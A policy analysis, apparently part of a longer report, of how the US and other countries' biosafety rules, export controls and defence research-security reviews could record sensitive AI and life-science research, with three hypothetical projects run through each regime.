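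Funding agencies also send a yearly report on the reviewed projects to the White House science office, the national security adviser and the Office of Management and Budget. The report includes any information institutions have provided about research with other funding. The third-party body will publish an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out anything sensitive.

On paper, OMB will have the broadest view because every agency will send it attestations, but how broad is uncertain. Agencies must pass on "all negative and positive" attestations "on all potential DGOF [dangerous gain-of-function] research" or international research of concern that they are considering for funding. If officials read this literally, OMB will receive attestations only on proposals that someone has already identified as potentially risky, including those whose investigators answered no. If they read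 it broadly, OMB will receive one for nearly every life-science proposal with a good chance of funding. The broad reading would produce a much better starting point for an inventory, because analysts could search the negative answers for mistakes. The policy also lets the third-party body audit up to a quarter of all negative attestations a year, which would be difficult if it had only a few of them.

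OMB may never see a proposal that an agency rejects on its scientific merits. The scientist may then find a private funder and do the work anyway. If the institution receives federal life-science money, its next annual report should include the project. Otherwise, there may be no record of the project after the original proposal.

No one is responsible for combining this information into a single list. GAO has repeatedly recommended that a single federal body assess the combined risk from high-containment laboratories, including those with private funding, but the government had not acted on this advice as of December 2025. The 2026 policy creates one body to review proposals but does not make anyone responsible for a national overview.

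### Guidance since July

Much depends on instructions that agencies still have to write. The policy gives two deadlines for these instructions, 120 days in one place and 180 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter deadline, which passed on November 17. The third-party body was due by October 18, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees.

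Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for the school's researchers, still listed no NIH guidance in late November. Projects that NIH had flagged as potentially dangerous will stay on hold until both the guidance and the review body are in place. Universities therefore had less than two months to build committees and train staff without knowing exactly what NIH would ask for.

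NIH has proposed a broader biosafety policy. The current guidelines cover research with laboratory-made or altered genetic material. The draft would also cover toxins and naturally occurring agents that cause human disease (NIH, 2026). An institution's leaders would have to give a written assurance that they will follow the policy. The assurance would need NIH's approval and would last four years. The public comment period ended on October 19.

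This would give NIH a fuller file on each institution's rules and procedures, but not a list of its projects. Details of individual projects are more likely to be in the minutes of institutional biosafety committees. Institutions have had to post these minutes on a public website since June 2025, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. The minutes are a rare public record of how institutions assess risk. But the draft covers research "in laboratory settings", so a project that consists only of training a model would probably never reach one of these committees.

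### When the work is only computation

The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational work unless an entity of concern takes part. Its restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make or alter a dangerous agent designed on a computer. A laboratory could use federal money to build a model that designs new viruses if its proposal did not include making the viruses.

The practical argument for this distinction is that concentrating on the physical step avoids burdening many computational laboratories over designs that may never work. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that someone has to make and test an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it works, and that many designs may fail. But the person who physically makes the design need not be the person who built the tool. Once the developer has released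 the model, someone with no federal grant can use it, and the developer's funding agency won't learn of it.

Institutions must evaluate all life-science research, including work the policy does not prohibit, and the policy's definition covers bioinformatics, the use of computing to study biological data. A team training a protein model would therefore still submit an attestation with its grant application. It would normally answer no, because the dangerous categories refer to research "with a biological agent" and the team has none. But the policy also directs investigators to consider "informational" and "technological" risks, so a cautious scientist might answer yes. Unless the agencies' guidance clarifies which answer is correct, two laboratories with nearly identical models could give opposite answers in good faith.

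A negative answer has some value for an inventory, since it comes with a proposal, a funder and a list of names. But it doesn't cover what data the model will use or who will be able to download the model. Agencies could easily fix this by adding a few factual questions for computational projects, such as whether the training data includes viruses that infect people and whether the team plans to release the weights. The questions would lengthen the forms for many harmless projects, though, and a team's plans can change after it receives funding.

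For now, the policy leaves AI to an interagency group that the White House science office is to convene. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes the group as an oversight body that will review how people use and develop the technology. But the policy gives the group only the task of monitoring the field, sets no deadline for its first meeting, and does not require anyone to send it information. The science office could share the annual reports it will receive from agencies, but those reports focus on reviewed pathogen research and will contain few purely computational projects.

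New federal rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA and related molecules may provide more information. Researchers need these molecules to turn a digital design into something physical. Under the rules, which the White House released on November 5, 2026, everyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy from suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence. NIH has given its grant holders until July 13, 2027 to comply. The rules include recordkeeping requirements, but they apply to suppliers and customers, and not necessarily to the developers of design tools. An order could show that a laboratory had moved from designing proteins to making them, but the records would begin only at that point. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also warned that current screening tools may fail to recognise some new AI-designed sequences.

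### Extending review to AI

Reviewing AI research in the same way would require a different first filter. A list of pathogens works because it is clear whether a proposal involves anthrax. For biological models, the nearest equivalent might be a list of sensitive training data, such as the biosecurity data levels that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed. Cyber tools and drone software have no obvious equivalent. The second filter would be easier to apply to AI, because a committee could ask whether a project is likely to produce a listed effect, such as the ability to break into protected networks without human help.

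Committees would also need new members, because a panel of microbiologists could judge whether a designed virus would be dangerous, but perhaps not whether an AI model could design one. The 2026 policy requires expertise in the life sciences, but not in AI. The third-party body must include a cybersecurity specialist, but need not include specialists in AI or computational biology.

Congress has so far considered narrower measures, none of which would require a computer science department to review its own projects. According to the Congressional Research Service, one Senate bill would have NIST write standards for biological datasets used in AI, and another would have NIST develop evaluation tools. Senators have also proposed an independent board to approve funding for high-risk life-science research.

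In Germany, such reviews can extend beyond biology to any discipline, including AI. In 2014 the country's main research funder, the DFG, and its national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, recommended that research institutions form committees for ethics in security-relevant research. These committees mainly advise researchers who bring them a case. This probably encourages frank discussion, because researchers can describe a worrying project without automatically putting a grant at risk. But researchers who see no problem have little reason to come forward, and the records stay largely within each institution.

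China created something more like a national register. Its ethics review measures, which took effect in December 2023, required institutions working on ethically sensitive topics in fields including life sciences, medicine and AI to form review committees. Activities on a national list of higher-risk work needed a second review by outside experts, and institutions had to register each approved activity on a government platform within 30 days.

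The Chinese list reflected wider ethical and political concerns, so it would make a poor inventory of dual-use research. Its AI entries included systems that could mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk. A model that designs proteins would not obviously qualify under either. The registration system is still a useful example, because an institution that has already reviewed a project can register it centrally with little extra work, and the government can use the same short form for every field. The US policy provides for reviews but has no central platform for registering them.

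### The three projects under US rules

Project A, the university laboratory training a biological design tool, would leave the most records. Its funding agency would have an attestation, a certification from the university and the names of the key researchers. The attestation would almost certainly be negative, so the project would look the same in the files as a study of soil bacteria.

If the laboratory decided to test its designs by making them, ordinary enzymes would still not meet the definition of dangerous research, but the university's biosafety committee might discuss the experiments and mention them in its public minutes. Future DNA orders would go through a supplier that screens them. If the team instead wanted to design an altered virus and then produce it, the full review would apply. A partner in a country of concern would trigger the prohibition even if the team did all the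 work on a computer.

The laboratory could also pay for the model with a gift from a foundation. The university would still have to evaluate the work, but its annual report needs to cover only research in the dangerous categories. A purely computational project would normally fall outside them, so the government might never receive a record of it.

Project B, the startup with target recognition software for drones, does no life-science research and has no federal grant. It therefore does not have to submit an attestation to anyone, and no change to the biology rules would apply to it.

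Project C is also outside the system, even if the student's university receives large sums from NIH, because the duty to evaluate research covers only the life sciences. If the student instead built an AI agent to operate biological design tools, the project would arguably count as bioinformatics, and the university would then have to evaluate it. With no biological agent involved, the result would probably again be negative, and no attestation would record it unless the student had applied for federal money.

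## Deemed-export rules: what licences reveal

The biology rules miss projects B and C because they cover only the life sciences. Export controls apply in every field, to both universities and companies, whoever pays for the work. Under US law, even releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a deemed export, which counts as an export to that person's home country.

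A deemed-export licence links a named person to a particular technology at a particular employer, much as an inventory entry would. But few employers apply for one, and open AI research almost never needs one.

### From control list to licence

Suppose a robotics professor wants a postdoctoral researcher from China to join a project. The university's export office starts with the Commerce Control List, the main US control list for dual-use items. Each entry has a five-character code based on what the item is and how well it performs. An entry may cover the information needed to develop or produce a sensor as well as the sensor itself. Items not on the list get the label EAR99 and seldom need a licence.

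If the project involves listed technology, the office asks whether the researcher would receive it. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) notes that the rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. Without a licence, the researcher could therefore use a controlled program but not read its source code. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign nationals. For everyone else, the relevant country is that of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so a scientist born in China who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

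The office also checks for exclusions. The important one for universities is the fundamental research exclusion, which exempts research meant for open publication from the dual-use rules. If it applies, the university has nothing to file.

If no exclusion applies, the office checks whether this technology needs a licence for this person. According to Mayer Brown, the answer depends on the technology, the recipient's nationality and institution, and the intended use. The professor might be free to share a file with a German colleague but need a licence to show it to the Chinese researcher.

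A licence application contains much of what an inventory would need. Officers at Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security check the name and address of every party, the item's code and the stated end use, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State can also review the application. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General examined 76 of the 17,801 applications for exports to China that the bureau approved between October 2017 and September 2022. It found no approvals that violated the regulations. The files are therefore probably reliable on the points officers check, which do not include what an AI model can do.

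### Why open research leaves no licence file

The exclusion goes back to a Cold War argument about Soviet access to American science. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that open scientific communication accounted for very little of the technology the Soviet Union was acquiring. Three years later, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189. The directive required the government to classify federally funded fundamental research at a university if national security required control of it. Otherwise, "no restrictions may be placed upon the conduct or reporting" of the research, except as provided by statute.

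The directive left little room for open research that officials still track. Commerce's regulations follow the same approach. They define fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists would normally publish and share widely with others in their field. The researchers must also not have agreed to keep any results back for proprietary or national security reasons.

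A university can lose the exclusion by accepting certain contract terms. If a company sponsors the robotics project and can veto publication, the results no longer qualify. They may also fail to qualify if a defence sponsor must approve foreign nationals before they join the team. A short sponsor review to protect a patent or remove the sponsor's own confidential data does not normally affect the exclusion. Even without the exclusion, no one needs a licence unless the technology is on the list and a foreign national receives it.

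The exclusion covers the results of the research, but not everything used to produce them. If the sponsor lends the laboratory its confidential source code, the university may need a licence before a foreign student can read it, even if the student's own results will be public.

Open research, which includes most academic AI, produces no licence applications, so an inventory cannot find it in licence records. A university may keep a memo explaining why the exclusion applies, but does not have to send it to the government. A laboratory could post the weights of a powerful biological design tool online without creating any export record. If it kept the weights private because they seemed dangerous, it could no longer claim the exclusion on the grounds that it intended to publish them, and would have to check the control list before sharing them with foreign colleagues.

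Employers who petition for certain work visas, including the H-1B, must certify whether the worker will need a deemed-export licence. This certification covers people doing open research, but it goes to the Department of Homeland Security and gives only the employer's conclusion, without describing the technology. It does not cover most foreign doctoral students, who usually enter on student visas.

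### AI on the control list

The control list has never had a general entry for AI. The closest it came was the AI diffusion rule, which Commerce issued in January 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, the rule required a licence for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so the release of a stronger open model would exempt more closed models.

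The rule probably did not cover deemed exports of weights, because Commerce had already excluded deemed exports from its related rules on advanced chips. This matters little for an inventory of small teams, which are very unlikely to train a closed model of that size.

Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to remove it. The decision also found that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

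The law firm Pillsbury advises exporters of covered weights to keep checking their transactions against the rule, because the limitation period for violations is five years. Commerce said in guidance, also from May 2026, that the pause covers only the diffusion rule's newer requirements. Companies headquartered in China still need a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm. The government therefore still collects files on chip sales, but companies have little reason to apply for a licence for model weights.

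A few software controls come closer to what small teams build. In January 2020 Commerce put a temporary control on software for training neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial imagery, which is close to what project B does. It applied only to programs with a particular set of features, including a graphical interface for marking examples of the object. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2023* counts 46 emerging or foundational technologies that the bureau had identified for control since 2018. The controls on 45 of these were multilateral. The exception was the control on the imagery software, which expired in January 2023.

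In cybersecurity, the list covers software designed to create, deliver or control programs that break into other systems, with exceptions for people who disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. In biology, it covers some software for machines that synthesise DNA, and in January 2025 Commerce added certain laboratory equipment. No entry specifically covers protein design models. A laboratory might need a licence to share technology for making a listed toxin, but not to share a model that designs ordinary enzymes.

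Commerce has also chosen to give up one set of AI-related records. Since October 2022, its advanced computing and chip-making rules have not required companies to get a licence before giving Chinese employees in the United States access to the controlled technology. Officials judged that the benefits of foreign talent outweighed the risk that an employee would unlawfully pass the technology to China. They rely partly on companies to track who has access.

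The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General did not challenge that decision but wanted Commerce to manage the resulting risk. Commerce had no programme for assessing whether the companies' controls worked. It agreed to take further action and planned more outreach to the companies. The companies therefore still hold the most useful records of who can see this technology, and Commerce does not know how good those records are.

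### What the licence counts show

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* gives a single figure for licence applications of all kinds, about 30,500 in calendar year 2025. The bureau has also published separate statistics on deemed exports for 2018 to 2022. According to figures credited to the bureau, it approved 281 deemed-export licences for Chinese nationals in 2021, 182 for Iranians, 99 for Indians and no more than 32 for any other nationality.

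These numbers are tiny compared with the more than two million foreign students and scholars GAO counted at US universities in 2019. Most of them were studying subjects that no control list covers, and many of the licences were presumably for company employees. The licence counts also reflect how strict the rules are for each country. Iranians need a licence for almost any technology on the list, so their high count may result more from US sanctions than from the sensitivity of their work.

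Sorting the licences by field would not isolate AI, because the control list has categories such as electronics, computers and telecommunications but none for AI. A licence in the computer category might concern the design of a processor without showing whether the employer also trained models.

The files are also a biased sample, even of controlled technology. CSET says applying is slow and expensive, so firms rarely do it unless they expect to succeed. In fiscal year 2023 the bureau approved 85% of all applications, returned 13% without action and denied 2%. The average application took 62 days in 2025. An employer who expects a refusal, or cannot wait two months, may hire someone else or keep the new employee away from the controlled part of the project. Neither choice creates a licence file, so an analyst who treated the low denial rate as a sign of low risk would miss these cases.

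### What auditors found at universities

GAO has examined universities' compliance three times. In 2006, it interviewed officials at 13 universities, chosen partly for their foreign student numbers and their licence applications. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Warns of Possible University Export Control Violations* (2006) noted that the auditors had found no violations. GAO nonetheless criticised the State and Commerce Departments for not fully assessing how much controlled information might reach foreign nationals through university research.

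The next audit, in 2020, was mostly about whether universities understood their obligations. GAO found that official guidance did not address the issues most relevant to them. Most of the nine universities GAO visited had robust practices in four areas of compliance, according to Arnold & Porter's *Export Control Compliance at University* (2020). Nine universities cannot represent the whole sector, and a sound compliance office shows only that a university can handle controlled work once someone has recognised it.

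In its 2022 audit, GAO criticised how agencies chose universities to visit and made eight recommendations to Commerce, Homeland Security and the FBI. The agencies accepted all of them. Commerce now assigns a special agent to each university it considers higher-risk, a group that included 29 universities by the end of fiscal year 2023.

Universities report some cases themselves. Commerce had received nine disclosures of possible deemed-export violations from universities, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024). Indiana University also disclosed that it had illegally exported genetically modified fruit flies carrying a controlled toxin. It avoided a fine but had to commit to more compliance training, among other measures. A conversation between a student and a supervisor is harder to check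 than a shipment like this, because there is no package to compare against a control list beforehand.

Commerce also looks for companies that should have applied for a licence. It made more than 658 enforcement visits in 2020 as part of its checks on deemed exports (Export Compliance Daily, 2021). These visits can reveal work that appears in no licence file, but the agents are checking compliance with the control list, so they have no particular reason to record AI projects that the list doesn't cover.

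None of the three audits measured how much controlled research universities do, so they can't be used to estimate an inventory's coverage, even for technology already on the control list.

### Schemes that record more

When the US Commerce Department added quantum computers and related technology to the control list in September 2024, it let employers share the technology with staff from countries such as China without individual licences, provided they report that access once a year. The government learns who has access to which technologies without making anyone wait for permission. A similar report could work for a few sensitive kinds of AI, but Commerce would first have to describe them in a list entry. Open university laboratories would still have nothing to report, because the fundamental research exclusion applies to their work.

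Until September 2024, Australia controlled the transfer of sensitive technology across its borders, but generally not between people inside the country. Amendments that took effect that month require a permit to supply listed technology to many foreign nationals within Australia, with prison terms of up to ten years for violations. The law exempts fundamental research and citizens of about two dozen friendly countries. It will therefore probably produce more records about companies and restricted contracts, but few about academic AI.

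Japan bases its deemed-export controls on a person's obligations rather than their nationality. Before May 2022, employers could generally share technology without a licence with foreigners who had lived in Japan for six months or worked there, because they counted as residents. The rule now also covers residents under strong foreign influence, including people who work for a foreign government or company, receive a large part of their income from a foreign state, or act on its instructions. It can apply to a Japanese professor with a second salary from a foreign university, and may not apply to a Chinese researcher with no such ties. Universities therefore have to ask their staff about outside jobs and income. The answers would help officials who are worried about a rival's military, but mostly stay with the university unless it needs a licence.

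In the European Union, exporting generally means sending something outside the Union's territory. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021) includes electronic transfers and technical descriptions given over the telephone in this definition. A professor in Munich who explains a listed technology to a Chinese doctoral student in the same room has not normally exported it, though separate rules on technical assistance can apply if the work is linked to weapons. The EU also exempts basic scientific research, but its definition is narrower than the United States' definition of fundamental research because it excludes work aimed mainly at a practical goal. The Commission advises research organisations to screen their projects and keep records, but the advice is not binding.

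Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme comes closest to recording open research. Many foreign nationals need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they begin postgraduate study or research in certain sensitive subjects, including parts of computer science. Applicants describe their proposed research and name the university, whether or not they plan to publish. If the project changes substantially, they may need a new certificate. The Guardian reported in 2023 that refusals had risen from 13 in 2016 to 128 in 2020 and 1,104 in 2022. The scheme began covering researchers as well as students in 2021, so part of the increase may come from having more applicants.

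The British certificate records would be a good starting point for a list of sensitive university projects, but they cover only teams that recruit foreign researchers who need a certificate. Citizens of the United Kingdom, the EU, the United States and several other countries do not need one, so a laboratory staffed entirely by them could build a highly dangerous tool without appearing in the records. The scheme also does not track what happens to a model after the researcher has finished.

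China keeps a catalogue of technologies that need an export licence. In August 2020 its commerce and science ministries added several kinds of AI, including speech synthesis and software that recommends content based on users' data. China's technology export regulations cover transfers abroad through trade, investment or technical cooperation. Licence applications therefore give the government information about planned exports, but not about research that stays in the country.

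### Pressure to narrow the exclusion

Some members of Congress want universities to track sensitive research more closely, even when it is open. One proposed amendment to the annual defence bill would have come close to creating an inventory of researchers. According to Mayer Brown, it would have required universities with Pentagon funding for research relating to export-controlled items to identify the researchers involved, track them after they left, and report to Commerce any later work with designated foreign entities. The researchers would also have had reporting duties. Congress left the amendment out of the final law.

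Another proposal, introduced in both chambers in September 2025, would bar federal money for fundamental research with certain foreign institutions, including any Chinese university that supports China's defence capabilities and any institution on a list the Pentagon keeps. The bill would leave the export exclusion in place but make it less useful, since a project could need no licence and still be ineligible for a federal grant. In November 2025, the White House science office asked the public how the government could better protect dual-use research while limiting the burden on researchers.

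Supporters of tighter rules argue that China's government deliberately uses joint institutes, talent programmes and university partnerships to bring American know-how into its military. In February 2026, two congressional committee chairmen wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor's collaborations in China. According to their letters, the professor had co-authored about 58 papers that acknowledged Energy Department support, 31 of them with people at a Chinese research centre on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that generally need a licence to receive US technology. The chairmen also allege that some of the professor's other work, funded by NASA, may have broken a law on cooperation with China.

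Defenders of the exclusion still see openness as an advantage because it attracts talented people and lets scientists build on one another's work. Employers made a similar case when Commerce asked for comments on whether to require deemed-export licences for advanced computing technology. Most commenters opposed the idea, saying licences would interfere with hiring, force out experienced employees and disrupt planning. Many presumably wanted to avoid the paperwork, so their predictions are weak evidence of how large the effect would be.

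The two sides disagree partly about what a licence could protect. If a laboratory is going to publish its results anyway, controlling them beforehand delays their spread by a few months at most. But a visiting researcher can also learn things that never appear in the paper, such as which experiments failed or how to get an unreliable system to work. This knowledge may be quite valuable for a robot or a chip factory, but there may be little left to learn in person about a small AI model whose developers publish the code and weights.

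The Stanford case also supports both sides. The exclusion may explain why there was no licence file, but the chairmen could count the papers because the work was open. If tighter rules led researchers to publish less or stop acknowledging their funders, officials would lose some of the evidence they now use.

Abolishing the exclusion would do less for an inventory of AI research than either side might expect. Universities would have to compare their open projects with the control list, and would find matches in areas such as chips and sensors. Most AI projects would still match nothing, because the list has few AI entries. Commerce would have to write those entries first, and it has been slow to do so. Miller & Chevalier, a law firm, described the bureau as relatively inactive from early 2025 to mid-2026, although the bureau had signalled more rules for the second half of 2026.

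### The three projects under export rules

Project A's university laboratory plans to publish its biological design tool, so the exclusion applies and its foreign students can work on everything. If a drug company paid for the project and insisted on keeping the model secret, the laboratory would have to check the control list, but it would probably find that a general protein model is not listed and needs no licence. A licence record would become likely only if the team wanted to give a foreign member unpublished technology for producing a listed pathogen or toxin. In Britain, however, a Chinese doctoral student joining the same laboratory might well have to describe the project to the Foreign Office before arriving.

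For project B, hiring matters more than the technology. The startup's target recognition code is a trade secret, so it cannot use the exclusion. If all four people are US citizens or permanent residents, they can develop the software without making a deemed export. If they hire an engineer from China, they must check whether the source code is on a control list. General-purpose image recognition may not be, now that the imagery control has expired. Software designed for military drones may fall under the State Department's stricter weapons rules, and the startup could then need approval to show the code to a foreign national of any country.

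A small company's founders may not know which export rules apply to their product. Asking the Commerce Department to classify it would give the government a technical description of a product that might appear in no grant file or paper. Commerce closed 3,700 such requests in fiscal year 2023 and took an average of 201 days to answer. But a company can also classify its own software, and one that needs to hire someone next month has a good reason to do so.

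Project C's student publishes the agent's code, which takes it out of Commerce's dual-use rules. The work before publication also counts as fundamental research if the student has accepted no restrictions. Even without the exclusion, a tool that finds flaws so that developers can repair them might fall outside the entry for intrusion software. If a security company hired the student and kept an improved version private, the company would have to consider export rules whenever a foreign colleague needed the source code. By then the original agent would be public, and anyone could have copied it.

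## What defence funders know about the research they pay for

Much open research has a grant file, though it rarely has an export licence. When a defence ministry pays for a university's AI project, it has the team's plans before the work starts, even if the results will be public. The US case is the best documented, and the funder there is the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War.

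### What the files contain

A grant proposal sets out the research question, methods, budget and team. UCSF's *DoD Research Security Requirements*, a guide for the university's researchers, says they must also disclose their appointments, affiliations, and other current and pending funding. These requirements stem from a White House memorandum on research security (2021). The Department of Defense can ask for updated funding details at any point in an award, and may stop paying because of what it learns. Researchers update the description of the science less often, mostly in progress reports.

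Defence-funded researchers generally also send their technical reports to the Defense Technical Information Center (DTIC), the department's central research library. Anyone can search the reports the department has cleared for public release. Officials and registered contractors can see others, depending on the restrictions on each. DTIC also runs a public database of defence grants with short abstracts, which would be an easy place to start looking for university AI projects.

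Defence contractors can charge part of the cost of their own research to their government contracts. Under the procurement rule, a contractor that charged more than $11 million of such research and bidding costs to the government in the previous year must describe the projects to DTIC and update the entries at least once a year. Smaller contractors may report voluntarily. The entries contain trade secrets, so neither the public nor other companies can search them. GAO found in 2020 that the department did not know how these projects fitted its own technology goals, so the reports had given it little overview even of its largest suppliers' research.

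### How the Pentagon reviews a university proposal

Since 2023, every defence agency and military service has had to carry out a security review of each fundamental research project it selects for an award. Proposals rejected on their scientific merits do not get this review, though the department may still have their text.

Reviewers use a template to confirm that a project is fundamental research, according to Crowell & Moring's *New US Department of Defense Policy Imposes Security Reviews*. Slides on the Department of Defense's *Policy for Risk Based Security Reviews of Fundamental Research* explain that the department does not conduct its more mature research in the open and protects it in other ways.

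The reviewers then check the team against a decision matrix, a table of risk factors that the department revises every year. The current version, published by the Department of War (2026) in March, applies to people who contribute significantly to designing or carrying out the project. Evidence can come from the proposal, publications, CVs, university websites or social media posts. For each of four factors, reviewers decide, without calculating a numerical score, whether the department must refuse the funding, require mitigation, or do nothing.

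| Factor | Rules out funding | Requires mitigation if it occurred in the past five years |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign talent programmes | A team member currently takes part in a "malign" programme | Signs that a team member took part, or a co-author who takes part |
| Foreign funding | Nothing | Money from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or from a "foreign entity of concern" |
| Patents | Nothing | A patent on US-funded work that someone filed first in one of those four countries, or first in another foreign country without disclosing it; a patent shared with someone at a listed organisation |
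| Listed organisations | Collaboration with a listed organisation on the proposed research, or funding for one | An affiliation with a listed organisation, or a co-author who has one |

A malign talent programme is, roughly, a foreign scheme that pays a researcher to do something improper, such as handing over unpublished data or hiding the arrangement from an employer. The definition also covers programmes sponsored by the four countries or by certain foreign universities.

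The listed organisations come from 13 US government lists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List, several sanctions lists and a list of companies connected with forced labour. According to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*, the 2025 matrix used only four lists but looked back ten years into a researcher's past, compared with five in the new version. The new version therefore covers many more organisations.

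If a professor of computer vision applies for a defence grant three years after writing a paper with someone at a listed Chinese university, the department must require mitigation, whatever the paper was about. Under its risk matrix, it is not supposed to reject her for the co-authorship alone. Programme officials choose the measures case by case. The University of Illinois' *Department of Defense (DoW) Updated Risk Matrix* gives mandatory reporting of international travel as one example. Hogan Lovells notes that the department has already asked universities to explain affiliations and to take steps over co-authors at listed organisations.

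The department can't pay for the new project if she works on it with that colleague, though for some universities a senior official may grant a waiver on national security grounds. She also can't use equipment from a listed organisation, which could affect a laboratory that tests its software on a Chinese-made drone. According to the University of Illinois, officials told universities that this ban covers the funded project and not the whole campus.

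After a grant starts, the department must check every year that the people named in the progress report have not joined a malign talent programme. The matrix does not require a similar check on whether the project has produced something more dangerous than its proposal suggested.

### The list of foreign institutions

One of the 13 lists is the Pentagon's, which focuses on academic research. Section 1286 of the 2019 defence authorisation act requires the department to name foreign institutions whose activities make it more likely that others will misappropriate US-funded research. The July 23, 2026 version includes 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

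Congress has steadily given the list more force. AAU, an association of research universities, describes amendments that require the department to examine awards periodically and to notify people it suspects of knowingly dealing with listed institutions. Those people can appeal. Since fiscal year 2026 the law has also barred the department from funding fundamental research done in collaboration with listed institutions. Congress left out the broader ban on federal funding that some members had wanted.

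The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* include the whole of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, but only one laboratory at Shenzhen University, which works on intelligent information processing. The only entry for Tsinghua University in Beijing is a centre for security and strategy. A US team working with Tsinghua's computer scientists would find no match on this list, though it would still have to check the other 12 lists. Each entry gives an institution's names and country, but not the research that worried the department.

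### One repository for all the reviews

Each defence agency and service could design its own review process, so the results were scattered. In January 2026 the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, signed a memorandum ordering a department-wide repository of risk reviews. The Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* adds that the department will develop automated vetting and continuous monitoring "where practicable". The department also plans to standardise how researchers report foreign support.

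The memorandum also requires annual spot checks of every fundamental research award that already has mitigation measures and of at least 25% of the others, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Jan 12, 2026* (2026). If the department picked a new random 25% of the others each year, one of these awards lasting three years would have about a 58% chance (1 − 0.75^3) of being checked at least once. The real figure could be higher or lower because officials may choose awards they already find suspicious.

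For an inventory, the repository would be a great improvement on files in a dozen offices. An analyst could ask which defence-funded professors have co-authors at a listed university and perhaps get an answer the same day. Finding out which of them are training protein models would be much harder, because the reviews are about the researchers' connections and the analyst would have to go back to the proposals.

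The memorandum also tells defence agencies to require grant numbers in all publications, according to the University of Illinois. This instruction may prove just as useful, because software could use the numbers to connect a proposal to its results, and officials could see how a project had changed since they funded it. The benefit depends on researchers giving the right numbers. Illinois tells its staff to cite only grants that supported the study and to show which author each grant paid for. A researcher who lists every grant she holds could make a harmless collaboration look as if the Pentagon had funded it.

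### Thirty universities, two weeks

On August 17, 2026, the Department of War announced that it had ordered about 30 universities to review their foreign collaborations and report by August 31, according to Braverman, Schroeder and Tom (2026), lawyers who advise on such matters. The universities had to look at academic, financial and research ties with institutions on the Section 1286 list, and at organisations linked to rebranded Confucius Institutes, the Chinese government's language and culture centres. They also had to assess how far those ties exposed sensitive or export-controlled research, and end problematic partnerships. Universities that did not comply could lose eligibility for future federal research funding.

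The department did not name the universities. *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (Hollingsworth, 2026) reported that an official told the Associated Press they included Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Johns Hopkins. DefenseScoop, which covers defence technology, obtained more names, including Portland State University and the University of Delaware, but not the reasons for the selection. Without those reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the department chose the riskiest universities or just the ones with the most visible ties.

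The results came on October 19. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reports that all 30 universities had "fully mitigated" their relationships with listed institutions and had taken more than 80 actions to end ties. Some of these actions were precautionary and involved organisations not on the list. The department praised seven universities, including Virginia Tech and the University of Texas at Austin, for going further than it had asked. The College Fix's *Universities end 80 foreign agreements after national security audit* (2026) describes the 80 relationships as ones that "have been or will be terminated", so some had not yet ended.

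That is just under three actions per university. The published figures don't distinguish a student exchange from a joint laboratory, or show how many of the agreements involved AI. The universities' own reports may be more informative, because they had to assess how exposed their sensitive research was. But two weeks is a short time to do that across a large university, and a university that asked its departments for a list of signed agreements would have missed informal work between individual scientists.

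Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. She told Hollingsworth that the council had helped develop the first version of the list and that most of its members had since moved away from partnerships with the listed institutions. She also feared that universities would have to answer for partnerships older than the list. The results don't settle this dispute. A partnership was not necessarily harmful because a university ended it under threat of losing federal money, and a university with little at stake in an old agreement would probably have dropped it anyway.

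### Counting papers with Chinese partners

The pressure for these measures came largely from Congress. In September 2025 the House Select Committee on China published an investigation of defence-funded research with Chinese partners. The committee counted about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025, according to its *ICYMI* (2026). More than 700 of them involved organisations affiliated with China's defence research and industrial base. In his memorandum, Michael ordered an assessment of the damage in selected cases from the committee's reports.

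A count like this needs no cooperation from the universities and can reach every openly published paper. But its accuracy depends on two details printed on each paper, the funding acknowledgement and the authors' affiliations, and universities have reason to distrust both. Hogan Lovells, whose lawyers advise universities, calls the focus on co-authors "a real challenge" because modern papers can have many international authors, some of whom contributed very little. Affiliations can also make work done entirely in Illinois look like a collaboration with China, if a former student has since moved to a listed university and the paper gives that address. The University of Illinois therefore tells researchers to give the institution where the work took place.

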